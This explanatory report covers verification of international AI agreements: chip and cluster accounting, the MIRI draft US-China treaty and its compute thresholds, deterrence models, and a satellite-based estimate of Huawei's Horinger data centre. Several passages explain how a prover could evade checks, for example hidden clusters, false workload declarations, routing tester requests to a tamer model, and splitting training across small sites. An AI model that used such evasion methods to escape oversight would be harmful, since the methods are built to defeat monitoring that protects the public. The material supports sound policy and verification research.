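# Verifying international AI agreements: where AI systems run and what software they execute

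## What a verifier has to check, and why software makes it hard

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. A state that limits its AI systems, or promises to test them before release, puts itself at a disadvantage if a rival makes the same promise and secretly breaks it. In nuclear and chemical arms control, governments addressed this by letting inspectors count, measure and take samples. An AI agreement would need something comparable, but most of what it would regulate is software, and the machines that run the software may be in one country, belong to a company in another and serve a customer in a third.

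Specialists borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the state or company that makes a claim about its chips or the programs on them. The verifier is the state or body that checks the claim without trusting the prover. It can be a rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's arsenals, or a third party such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

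### Chips, clusters and the work they do

AI chips, also called GPUs or accelerators, are processors for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, made by the US company Nvidia. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, writes in the *Summary* of its draft treaty that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. An H100 server is a metal box with its own memory and network ports, and it usually holds eight of these chips. Fast cables and switches join servers into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on one problem. A data centre is the building that houses the servers, their power supply and their cooling. It may contain several clusters, so a verifier with a complete list of data centres may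 still not know about every cluster.

The chips produce and run models. A model consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers, stored as files, that determine how an input becomes an output. Training computes those weights from data. A program feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats with the next batch. In a large training run, the chips divide the work and must combine their adjustments at every step, so they need fast links between them. Inference means running the finished model to answer a user's request, with the weights fixed. Each request occupies a few chips for a short time, so a company can spread inference over many sites. Training can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts (inference), and a program then adjusts the weights according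 to how well the attempts scored (training).

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. It follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 percent of peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A thousand chips would need two and a half years to reach the same total as the ten thousand.

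Those numbers explain why most proposals start from hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, sets out the case for controlling AI through processing capacity, or compute. Advanced AI needs a great deal of compute, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical, so outsiders can detect and count them and their owners can deny others access, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Production is also concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, considers tracking electricity or algorithms instead but rejects both, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms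 take up almost no space.

### Why software resists inspection

A ballistic missile is many metres long, comes out of a factory that satellites can watch, and has one purpose. Inspectors can count missiles, and a missile stays the same after they count it. Nerve agents are easier to hide, but they leave chemical traces. Sarin, for example, breaks down in soil into characteristic compounds that a laboratory can detect after the agent itself is gone. In both cases, the forbidden item differs physically from permitted ones, and either it or its residue stays in place long enough for inspectors to examine it.

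Model weights have neither property. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single storage drive. It can be copied in about twenty seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, a common speed in AI clusters. A prover can delete a forbidden model in front of witnesses and keep a copy on a drive elsewhere, and no inspection of the cluster would reveal it. An inspection also goes out of date quickly, because engineers routinely replace models and the code around them, and swapping one model for another of similar size changes nothing that a visitor or a camera could see.

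The hardware also reveals little about how it is being used. The same H100 can train a model for reading X-rays, serve a chatbot or search for weaknesses in another country's power grid, and the racks look alike in all three cases. Baker and colleagues describe going from locating a data centre to determining its use as a large leap. A treaty that permits the chips but restricts their use has to deal with this difficulty, which an outright ban on certain chips would avoid.

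Baker and colleagues give three reasons why a verifier cannot rely only on sending test requests to a company's public products. Such tests miss every system that is not public, such as one that a state runs for cyberattacks or disinformation. A dishonest operator may recognise the tester by the wording of the requests or the address they come from, and route them to a tamer model. The tests also measure how a model behaves, not how it was trained, which matters when the rule concerns training. Inspecting the model's files is not enough either, because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's abilities from its weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls present techniques inadequate for verifying a model's inner workings to another party, and adds that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify.

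Secrecy also makes verification difficult. A foreign inspector who learned the design of a warhead would still have to build one, but an inspector who copied a model's weights could run the model on any suitable cluster. Training code is nearly as valuable, and the training data may contain private information about millions of people. Baker and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disclosure. A list of who owns which clusters is only moderately sensitive. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but Washington and Moscow accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. An account of what the clusters have been running is more sensitive because it contains the AI companies' core intellectual property.

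Cryptography eases this problem somewhat. A prover can give the verifier a hash of a weights file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes but does not reveal its contents. Months later, the verifier can use the hash to confirm that a file submitted for testing is the one the prover registered. The two sides can also agree on a test program, run it on hardware that both consider secure, and release only a "pass" or "fail" result. But a hash is not evidence that the chips ran the registered file, or that they ran nothing else. Most of the technical work on verification is an attempt to supply that evidence.

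### Four questions

Baker and colleagues took a framework of the IAEA's as their starting point, adapted it to AI, and checked their findings in interviews with 18 specialists. Their scheme begins with declarations. Owners of large clusters report what they own, and users report what they ran, including weights, data and code, through technology that keeps the contents confidential. A program or set of programs running on AI chips is a workload, and "declared" means that the verifier has received a report of it. The verifier then has four questions to answer:

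1. Are the declared workloads described truthfully?
2. Do those workloads obey the rules?
3. Do the declared chips run anything else?
4. Do undeclared chips exist?

The subtlest way to cheat is to misdescribe the work. A prover might report training a narrow medical model when its chips were training a general one, or submit harmless training data that had nothing to do with the weights in use. It could also file false reports of inference or of non-AI work, such as a weather simulation. To catch any of this, the verifier needs evidence that ties a result to the computation that supposedly produced it. One way to get that evidence is recomputation, in which the verifier reruns part of the claimed work and checks whether the result matches.

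A truthful declaration can still describe a violation. Baker and colleagues give the examples of a prover who openly reports a deployment, hoping nobody will notice that it lacked a required approval, and a prover who honestly lists training data that includes prohibited biological sequences. The verifier therefore has to test models and data against the agreement's rules, which could include a risk evaluation before release, a halt to further development of a dangerous model, a limit on military models or a duty to publish. The paper argues for building verification tools before the rules are settled because most of the work is the same under all of them: identifying which models, data and code the chips really used. That argument is fair, but it leaves open whether the rules are any good, and the paper concedes that a limit on training operations or a benchmark score may fail to capture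 the harm that worried the negotiators.

To check that declared chips run nothing else, a verifier has to account for all of their computing time. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and its declared workloads over 90 days account for 700,000 of the 900,000 available chip-days. The verifier has to know whether the chips were idle for the other 200,000. That much computing equals more than 2,200 chips running for the whole period, enough for a serious undeclared project. A careful cheat would hide the gap by overstating how much computing the declared work required, so the verifier also needs an independent estimate of how efficiently that work can run.

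Undeclared chips may be in a secret building, in an unreported hall of a known data centre, or in many small sites controlled by one owner. They may also be rented abroad, outside the verifier's reach.

If the answers to all four questions are satisfactory, a large violation is logically impossible, because every large use of chips is declared and compliant. In practice any answer could be wrong, and a rational cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose a verifier would catch 90% of violations that involve false descriptions, rule-breaking or unreported use of known chips, but only 20% of those that rely on a hidden cluster. Cheats would then use hidden clusters, so the regime would catch only about 20% of violations, and money spent on improving the other three checks would be largely wasted. A cheat could also commit several violations, each too small to detect on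 its own. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues propose a margin of safety, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that the agreement treats as a violation.

The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues covers only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips at work for months. Covering anything smaller would push inspections toward university laboratories and home computers, and the activity would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. This is the most serious gap in the approach, and it exists because weights are so easy to copy. Training an advanced model takes a large cluster, but running a stolen or hidden copy for a single purpose may not, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model has to run at scale to be dangerous. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time as chips improve, factories make more of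 them, and better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to monitor the newest systems while governments prepare defences, and do not expect it to hold back a given capability indefinitely.

### Six layers of verification

A "layer", in Baker and colleagues' vocabulary, is a family of similar methods that could answer all four questions by itself if fully built. They propose six:

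- Security features inside AI chips control which system software can load, and let the chip sign a statement about its identity and that software, which specialists call attestation.
- Network taps on the cables between chips copy or record the traffic, and the verifier compares it with the declared workload.
- Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, from which the verifier estimates how much computing took place and whether the declared work accounts for it.
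- Whistleblower programmes protect and reward employees who report violations to the verifier in confidence.
- Interviews with engineers and managers may bring out contradictions in a false account.
- National intelligence agencies look for violations by their own means, including informants, hacking and intercepted communications.

Satellite images and published information can support these layers, but the authors consider them too weak to form one.

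If each of six independent layers caught only half of all violations, a cheat would slip past all six about once in 64 attempts. That estimate depends on the layers failing independently. The paper calls them "largely independent", which seems right between the technical and the human layers, since a flaw in a chip does not make an engineer less likely to report a violation. Independence is more doubtful within each group. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if a project employs a small and committed staff, which also makes informants harder to recruit. The chips, the taps and the computers that analyse the recordings could all come from suppliers that one side distrusts.

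The layers also differ in how ready they are for use. Baker and colleagues judge that the three human layers could start with little preparation, although nobody knows how effective they would be. Chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but insecure chips might have to be taken out of use. Some taps and sensors could be fitted to chips already in service. Baker and colleagues think a capable state could probably get around all three technical layers today, and will be able to until research on them has made substantial progress. Experts are unusually divided on whether that progress will come. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that their estimates for chip-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Since sophisticated versions would take years to reach enough of the world's chips, the board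 suggests starting with self-reporting and with cryptographic records that are hard to falsify.

A verification system that monitors every large cluster could leak the information it collects or concentrate power in whoever runs it. Some designs can also switch chips off, and for those Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Otherwise they separate detection from punishment, as nuclear practice does. The IAEA reports apparent violations, and states decide how to respond, mainly through the UN Security Council. Refusing to admit inspectors can itself count as a violation, which reduces what a prover gains by refusing.

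### What states have agreed

None of the main international commitments on AI from the autumn of 2026 provides for checks on chips or on the software they run.

The United States and China have gone furthest in talking to each other. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, during regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted by the state-owned Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments made the dialogue formal and agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and gives November as the date of the next round. The White House fact sheet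 uses nearly the same wording, but with President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The fact sheet doesn't specify what counts as an incident, as Stan pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That seems to rule out an inspectorate like the IAEA, but not necessarily checks that two governments carry out on each other.

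It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump's forthcoming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a dialogue session. The next day, Bessent announced one substantive result, an agreement between the two leaders that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's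 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), include no means of checking the promise.

The promise would be hard to check because whether a person or a program took a decision depends on software and procedure inside a military command, one of the places a state is least likely to admit a foreign inspector. The computing involved may also be small. In discussing limits on military models, Baker and colleagues note that small systems often suffice for narrow applications, and those systems fall below the scale at which their methods work.

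The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has a wider membership but lacks the two states that matter most, the United States and China. Its signatories are six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Outside testing can show how a model behaves when a company submits it, but not which models the company's chips are running.

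On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to draw up a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That oversight could in principle include inspections, but his appeal does not oblige any government to accept them.

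## A draft treaty between the United States and China

The only AI treaty texts that would oblige governments to admit inspectors come from outside government. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. All four authors work at MIRI, and the text reflects the institute's view that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. It aims to stop progress towards such systems, for decades if necessary, while leaving people free to use existing models. The United States and China would start the pact and bring in other states later. The paper says the political will for this does not yet exist. The draft is still useful to readers who reject its premise, because it contains numbers they can test.

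### What the articles require

The draft limits two quantities: the arithmetic in a training run, and the number of chips that anyone may keep outside monitored buildings.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 operations | Free, with no report |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 | The state reports code, data and size in advance; US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
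| Training run above 10^24 | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Ban |
| Cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent | The state declares it and keeps it in a monitored facility |

The separate limit on further training addresses models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall published weights, but the limit would at least prevent large modifications to them.

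These are strict limits. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations and would have broken the ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which forbid training above a set number of operations. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27, so the MIRI draft's is a thousandth of the highest. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They therefore chose a training size at which they expected models to be harmless and left some margin.

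An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the treaty by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body works under the Council and keeps the register of chips and a list of approved training techniques. Its director-general can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council confirms it. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions. Both countries also run their own verification programmes and receive everything the technical body collects, unfiltered.

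The draft treaty gives each state 120 days to register its clusters, including the location, type, number and connections of the chips. The state must update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. The draft provides for continuous checks at declared sites, using resident inspectors, cameras, sensors, features inside the chips and reruns of declared work. If those methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This gives a state that wants to keep using its chips a reason to make them easy to check.

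The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States cannot have a building in China inspected unless China agrees. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of fifteen states that could order an inspection by simple majority. The newer arrangement is probably easier for two great powers to sign, though it removes the only way to force an inspection in either country. A veto would arouse suspicion, but the draft sets no penalty for it, so the other side would have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum.

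### From a forbidden program to a countable chip

MIRI says that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. The draft therefore controls the software through the chips that a large training run needs, because limiting how many chips can run unobserved limits how much computation anyone can do in secret. Besides TSMC, the chip supply has two bottlenecks that inspectors could use: Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and the Dutch firm ASML, which is the only builder of the machines that print the finest circuits.

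The link between the two limits is the formula for the size of a training run, solved for time:

T = C / (N × F × u)

C is the permitted number of operations, N the number of chips, F the peak speed of each and u the share of that speed achieved in practice. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, and its authors assume that a cheat would achieve half of that. Sixteen chips, the size above which a cluster must be declared, would reach the banned threshold in

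T = 10^24 / (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Their figure is better for planning, since the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation. For 10,000 chips, the same calculation gives 2.3 days with 16-bit numbers and 1.2 days with 8-bit numbers.

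A hidden group of 16 chips would therefore have to run for years, risking discovery throughout, while a cluster of 10,000 could complete a violation over a weekend. Periodic visits are useless against the larger cluster, so inspectors have to know about it from the start and watch it continuously. For this reason, an appendix to the draft has authorities bring clusters above 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest get up to two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text. The two-year period also leaves a gap, because an owner who did not declare 50 chips could reach the banned threshold in under eight months.

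Smaller clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with around 10,000 chips, partly by satellite. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least ten clusters of 10,000.

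A cheat could also divide the work among groups of chips too small to declare. A hundred groups of 16 chips would together need about a week if they could cooperate without losing speed. The draft tries to prevent this by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second or work on the same job. The last condition covers this scheme, but inspectors can't apply it to groups they don't know exist. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish ways of training across distant sites. One remedy it considers is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed.

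### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

The formula gives the time that a given amount of arithmetic takes, but the same amount can produce a more capable system each year. The draft uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three a year. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of three to a factor of sixty.

A model that needs 10^25 operations today is ten times over the limit. At a threefold improvement each year, a developer could build its equal within the limit after about two years and one month. At a sixtyfold improvement, it would take about seven months. The limit on unmonitored chips would also weaken over time. At the threefold rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection. After three years it would be less than a single H100, and inspectors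 would have to start considering home computers. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

Because the technical body cannot keep lowering the thresholds for decades, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better AI chips or ways of making them, training across scattered sites, and methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. A division of the technical body would sort such work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

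Verifying a ban on research is harder than counting chips. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred of them critical, so a government would have trouble gathering many of them in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, which also makes verification easier. According to the draft, though, a few people with ordinary hardware, working on a different approach to AI, might escape notice.

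The larger threat to this part of the treaty is AI that does the research itself. Barnett observes that restrictions on human researchers would then achieve far less, and that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Scher and colleagues let existing models run under the draft because, in August 2025, they did not think those models were capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. That judgement is now outdated, because the leading companies use their models for a growing part of their own research. A treaty signed today would have to control what models do as well as how large they are, and Scher and colleagues say that controlling what models do is much harder.

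### Could inspectors do the job?

Whether this kind of verification is practical depends on how much physical access inspectors are given. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the state being inspected owns the chips and will spend billions of dollars on evasion. They want checks that make cheating at least a hundred times harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take a hundred times as long. Most of the methods they review need years of development, but they are still hopeful because physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

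When Scher and Thiergart wrote, for example, chips that securely report their own location were at least two years away, but inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost at once. Similarly, to tell training from inference, engineers could rewire a data centre instead of waiting for tamper-proof monitors on every chip. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links among themselves and only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry users' questions and the model's answers, which are short texts, but not the far bulkier adjustments that chips must exchange during a large training run. The inspector needs access to the cables but never sees the code. The method fails if developers learn to train with much less traffic, and Scher and Thiergart count such advances among the main difficulties.

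Rival states are less willing to grant this sort of access than any other. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their argument is sound as engineering, but it turns a technical problem into a political one that is at least as large.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford, set themselves a harder test. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve fast, that armies and intelligence services would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work without exposing it. They reached three main findings:

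- States could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others after heavy investment. Rules for AI in data centres fall in the latter group.
- Detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive uses, above all weapons, face technical and political barriers that may rule out agreement.
- Research and policy in the near term can make later verification cheaper and less threatening to the states that submit to it.

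Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify the kind of rule in the MIRI draft, a limit on what data centres compute, if they tried today, but could after five years of serious effort. This verdict is not directly comparable with Scher and Thiergart's seemingly more optimistic one, because Harack and colleagues want checks that keep the prover's secrets, whereas Scher and Thiergart ask what is possible if the prover opens its facilities to inspection. Aaron Scher is an author of both studies and the draft treaty, so the three are not independent.

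Harack and colleagues doubt that new features inside AI chips will arrive soon, since the chips are extremely complex and a rival can't examine a finished one fully without destroying it. Simpler devices placed elsewhere in the data centre might take only months to design and build. Much of their research agenda follows from this preference. They call for:

- hardware that makes a tamper-evident record of network traffic;
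- methods for inspecting servers and then guarding them against physical attack;
- a plan for a neutral data centre, which both sides build and neither can spy through, to run the checks;
- tests of how well the security features in current chips withstand the most capable attackers;
- ways to verify finished hardware, or to manufacture it jointly;
- movable data centres in containers, so that a military could submit to checks without revealing where its machines are;
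- tools for checking training data, code and exchanges with users as well as models.

None of this is exotic, but the neutral data centre would require two rivals to trust one building with their most valuable files.

### One side cheats, the other obeys its courts

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US security think tank, that AI arms control would harm the side that takes it seriously. They expect American companies to largely comply with a treaty because US courts would enforce it. In China, they argue, the Communist Party stands above the courts and would make sure Chinese companies did not comply. China is behind in models and chips, so it should want a slowdown that binds only the United States. They add that inspection cannot correct this imbalance, because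 the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They recommend that the United States deny China chips, tools and talent, and build as fast as it can.

The legal asymmetry is real, since an American executive who hid a cluster would have to fear prosecutors, journalists and employees' lawyers as well as foreign inspectors. But the MIRI draft puts American inspectors inside Chinese data centres and lets them refuse permission for a training run, so it does not depend on Chinese courts. The phishing example concerns the use of a model, which the draft mostly leaves alone, rather than the size of its training. The alternative that Dodge and Hochberg prefer also depends on knowing where chips are. As evidence that present controls leak, they cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips and at least eleven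 Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services. It seems unlikely that the United States could track chips better without inspectors than with them. Their objection is strongest on secret sites, the draft's weakest point, because China could use its veto to protect them.

A more general reply is that verification need not catch every cheat. It has to make cheating a bad bet. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two AI powers, works this out with example payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer from the other gets 3.2, and one that the other side catches in time falls back to the race and gets 1.0. If p is the probability of being caught, cheating does not pay when

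p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, which means p ≥ 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent.

With these numbers, a verifier who would catch about one violation in three is enough to deter cheating. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values behind them. Even with other values, though, the more both sides gain from the agreement, the less likely detection has to be. A state that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time, which is far too often for someone who believes, as MIRI does, that a single success could end humanity.

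The verifier must also discover cheating while there is still time to act on it. In Gan's example, a trailing country that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has paused. If it starts cheating after two years, it needs less than six months, because chips keep accumulating during the pause. The verifier then has half the time and needs roughly twice the monitoring. From month 19, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to the parties. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by allowing its Council to cap the yearly production of AI chips. A cap would slow the growth of computing capacity, which Gan assumes doubles every six months.

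### Caught, and then what?

Gan's 32 percent holds only if the other side responds to a violation it detects. If it does nothing, the cheater gets 3.2 whether caught or not, so even certain detection does not deter cheating. In Dodge and Hochberg's historical example, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the wars but lacked the will to enforce it, so better inspectors would not have helped.

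Under the MIRI draft, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions. Because the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China can block these measures. The real sanction between them is therefore Article XII, which lets any party with credible evidence act alone. That party should normally try trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other parties promise not to treat this as aggression. A small state might take that threat seriously, but the United States and China, both nuclear powers, probably would not believe it of each other.

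In Gan's model, the betrayed country responds more mildly, by resuming its own AI development. That threat is credible only if racing is better than falling behind. This holds in the example, where a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but if the chance were 60 percent and the other values stayed the same, waiting would be better. A government that accepted MIRI's view of the danger would therefore have the least reason to carry out the threat. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. The argument is plausible for sanctions or sabotage, but not for a threat to join the race.

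Detecting violations has some value even without punishment, because a state that is complying learns that the other is not. The agreement then usually ends. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the START nuclear treaties as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement, and Russia suspended its participation in the latest of them while accusing the United States of non-compliance. The MIRI draft would make this response difficult. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its large clusters, with no exception for a state that leaves because the other side cheated.

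## Huawei's Horinger site: estimating a data centre from outside

Under the MIRI draft, American inspectors could enter a suspected building in China only if Beijing agreed. Otherwise the United States would have to judge the building from outside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI and its hardware, has already tried this on a campus that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's capacity from commercial satellite images and public documents.

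### From cooling units to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the equipment that removes the heat indicates how much computing a building can support. Most of that equipment stands on the roof or along the walls. In images with 30 centimetres or less to the pixel, an analyst can count the fans. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts the result into electrical power:

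IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that goes to servers and network equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

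Horinger has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the northern zone, one roof has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the next has no visible cooling. Modern AI servers have more than ten times the industry's average power density, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings probably hold no powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four finished buildings with dense cooling and used their model to estimate a combined IT power of 286 megawatts (MW).

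They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Three of the buildings seemed to be operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a database entry with a dated history of the site, lists their start dates as June 2025, May 2026 and August 2026, with the fourth expected to start in December. The entry also adjusts for empty racks. Reported occupancy in the Horinger area is about 76 percent, which reduces the 286 MW to 216 MW, including 170 MW for the three running buildings.

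For a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers of two 5.5-metre fans each, the cooling model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW derived from the water flow in a permit. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, although it had used the same data to tune the model. Further analysis suggests that four out of five estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

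Analysts can make much larger errors if they mistake one kind of equipment for another. Epoch AI took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Neither company was trying to mislead anyone, but a government that wanted to could copy Amazon's design and stop publishing the announcements and company documents on which the Horinger estimate partly rests.

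### From megawatts to chips

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the type from estimates of what Huawei was selling before each building opened, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips. One 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the site has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

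The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity. The estimate is precise enough for this comparison, since even at the top of the interval Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. It is much less useful for checking a declaration, because China could report 81,000 H100-equivalents and run another 60,000 in the same halls without contradicting the estimate. Those 60,000 could take under ten hours to perform the 10^24 operations that the MIRI draft forbids.

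The same reasoning gives a ceiling on the number of chips at any site. At Horinger, 170 MW for 113,000 chips is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network. Multiplying by 1.4 for cooling and other building loads gives 2.1 kilowatts. The four buildings would draw about 400 MW in all if every rack were full, so they could run at most

400,000 kW / 2.1 kW ≈ 190,000 chips.

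An error in any of the inputs moves that ceiling:

| Input changed | New value | Ceiling on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total power, wrong by a factor of 1.4 | 286 or 560 MW | 136,000 or 267,000 |
| IT power per chip, wrong by 20 percent | 1.8 or 1.2 kW | 159,000 or 238,000 |
| Peak PUE | 1.2 instead of 1.4 | 222,000 |
| All three, each allowing more chips | 560 MW, 1.2 kW, 1.2 | 389,000 |

At 76 percent occupancy, the site would hold about 145,000 chips instead of 190,000, and Huawei could fill the remaining racks without changing anything on the roof.

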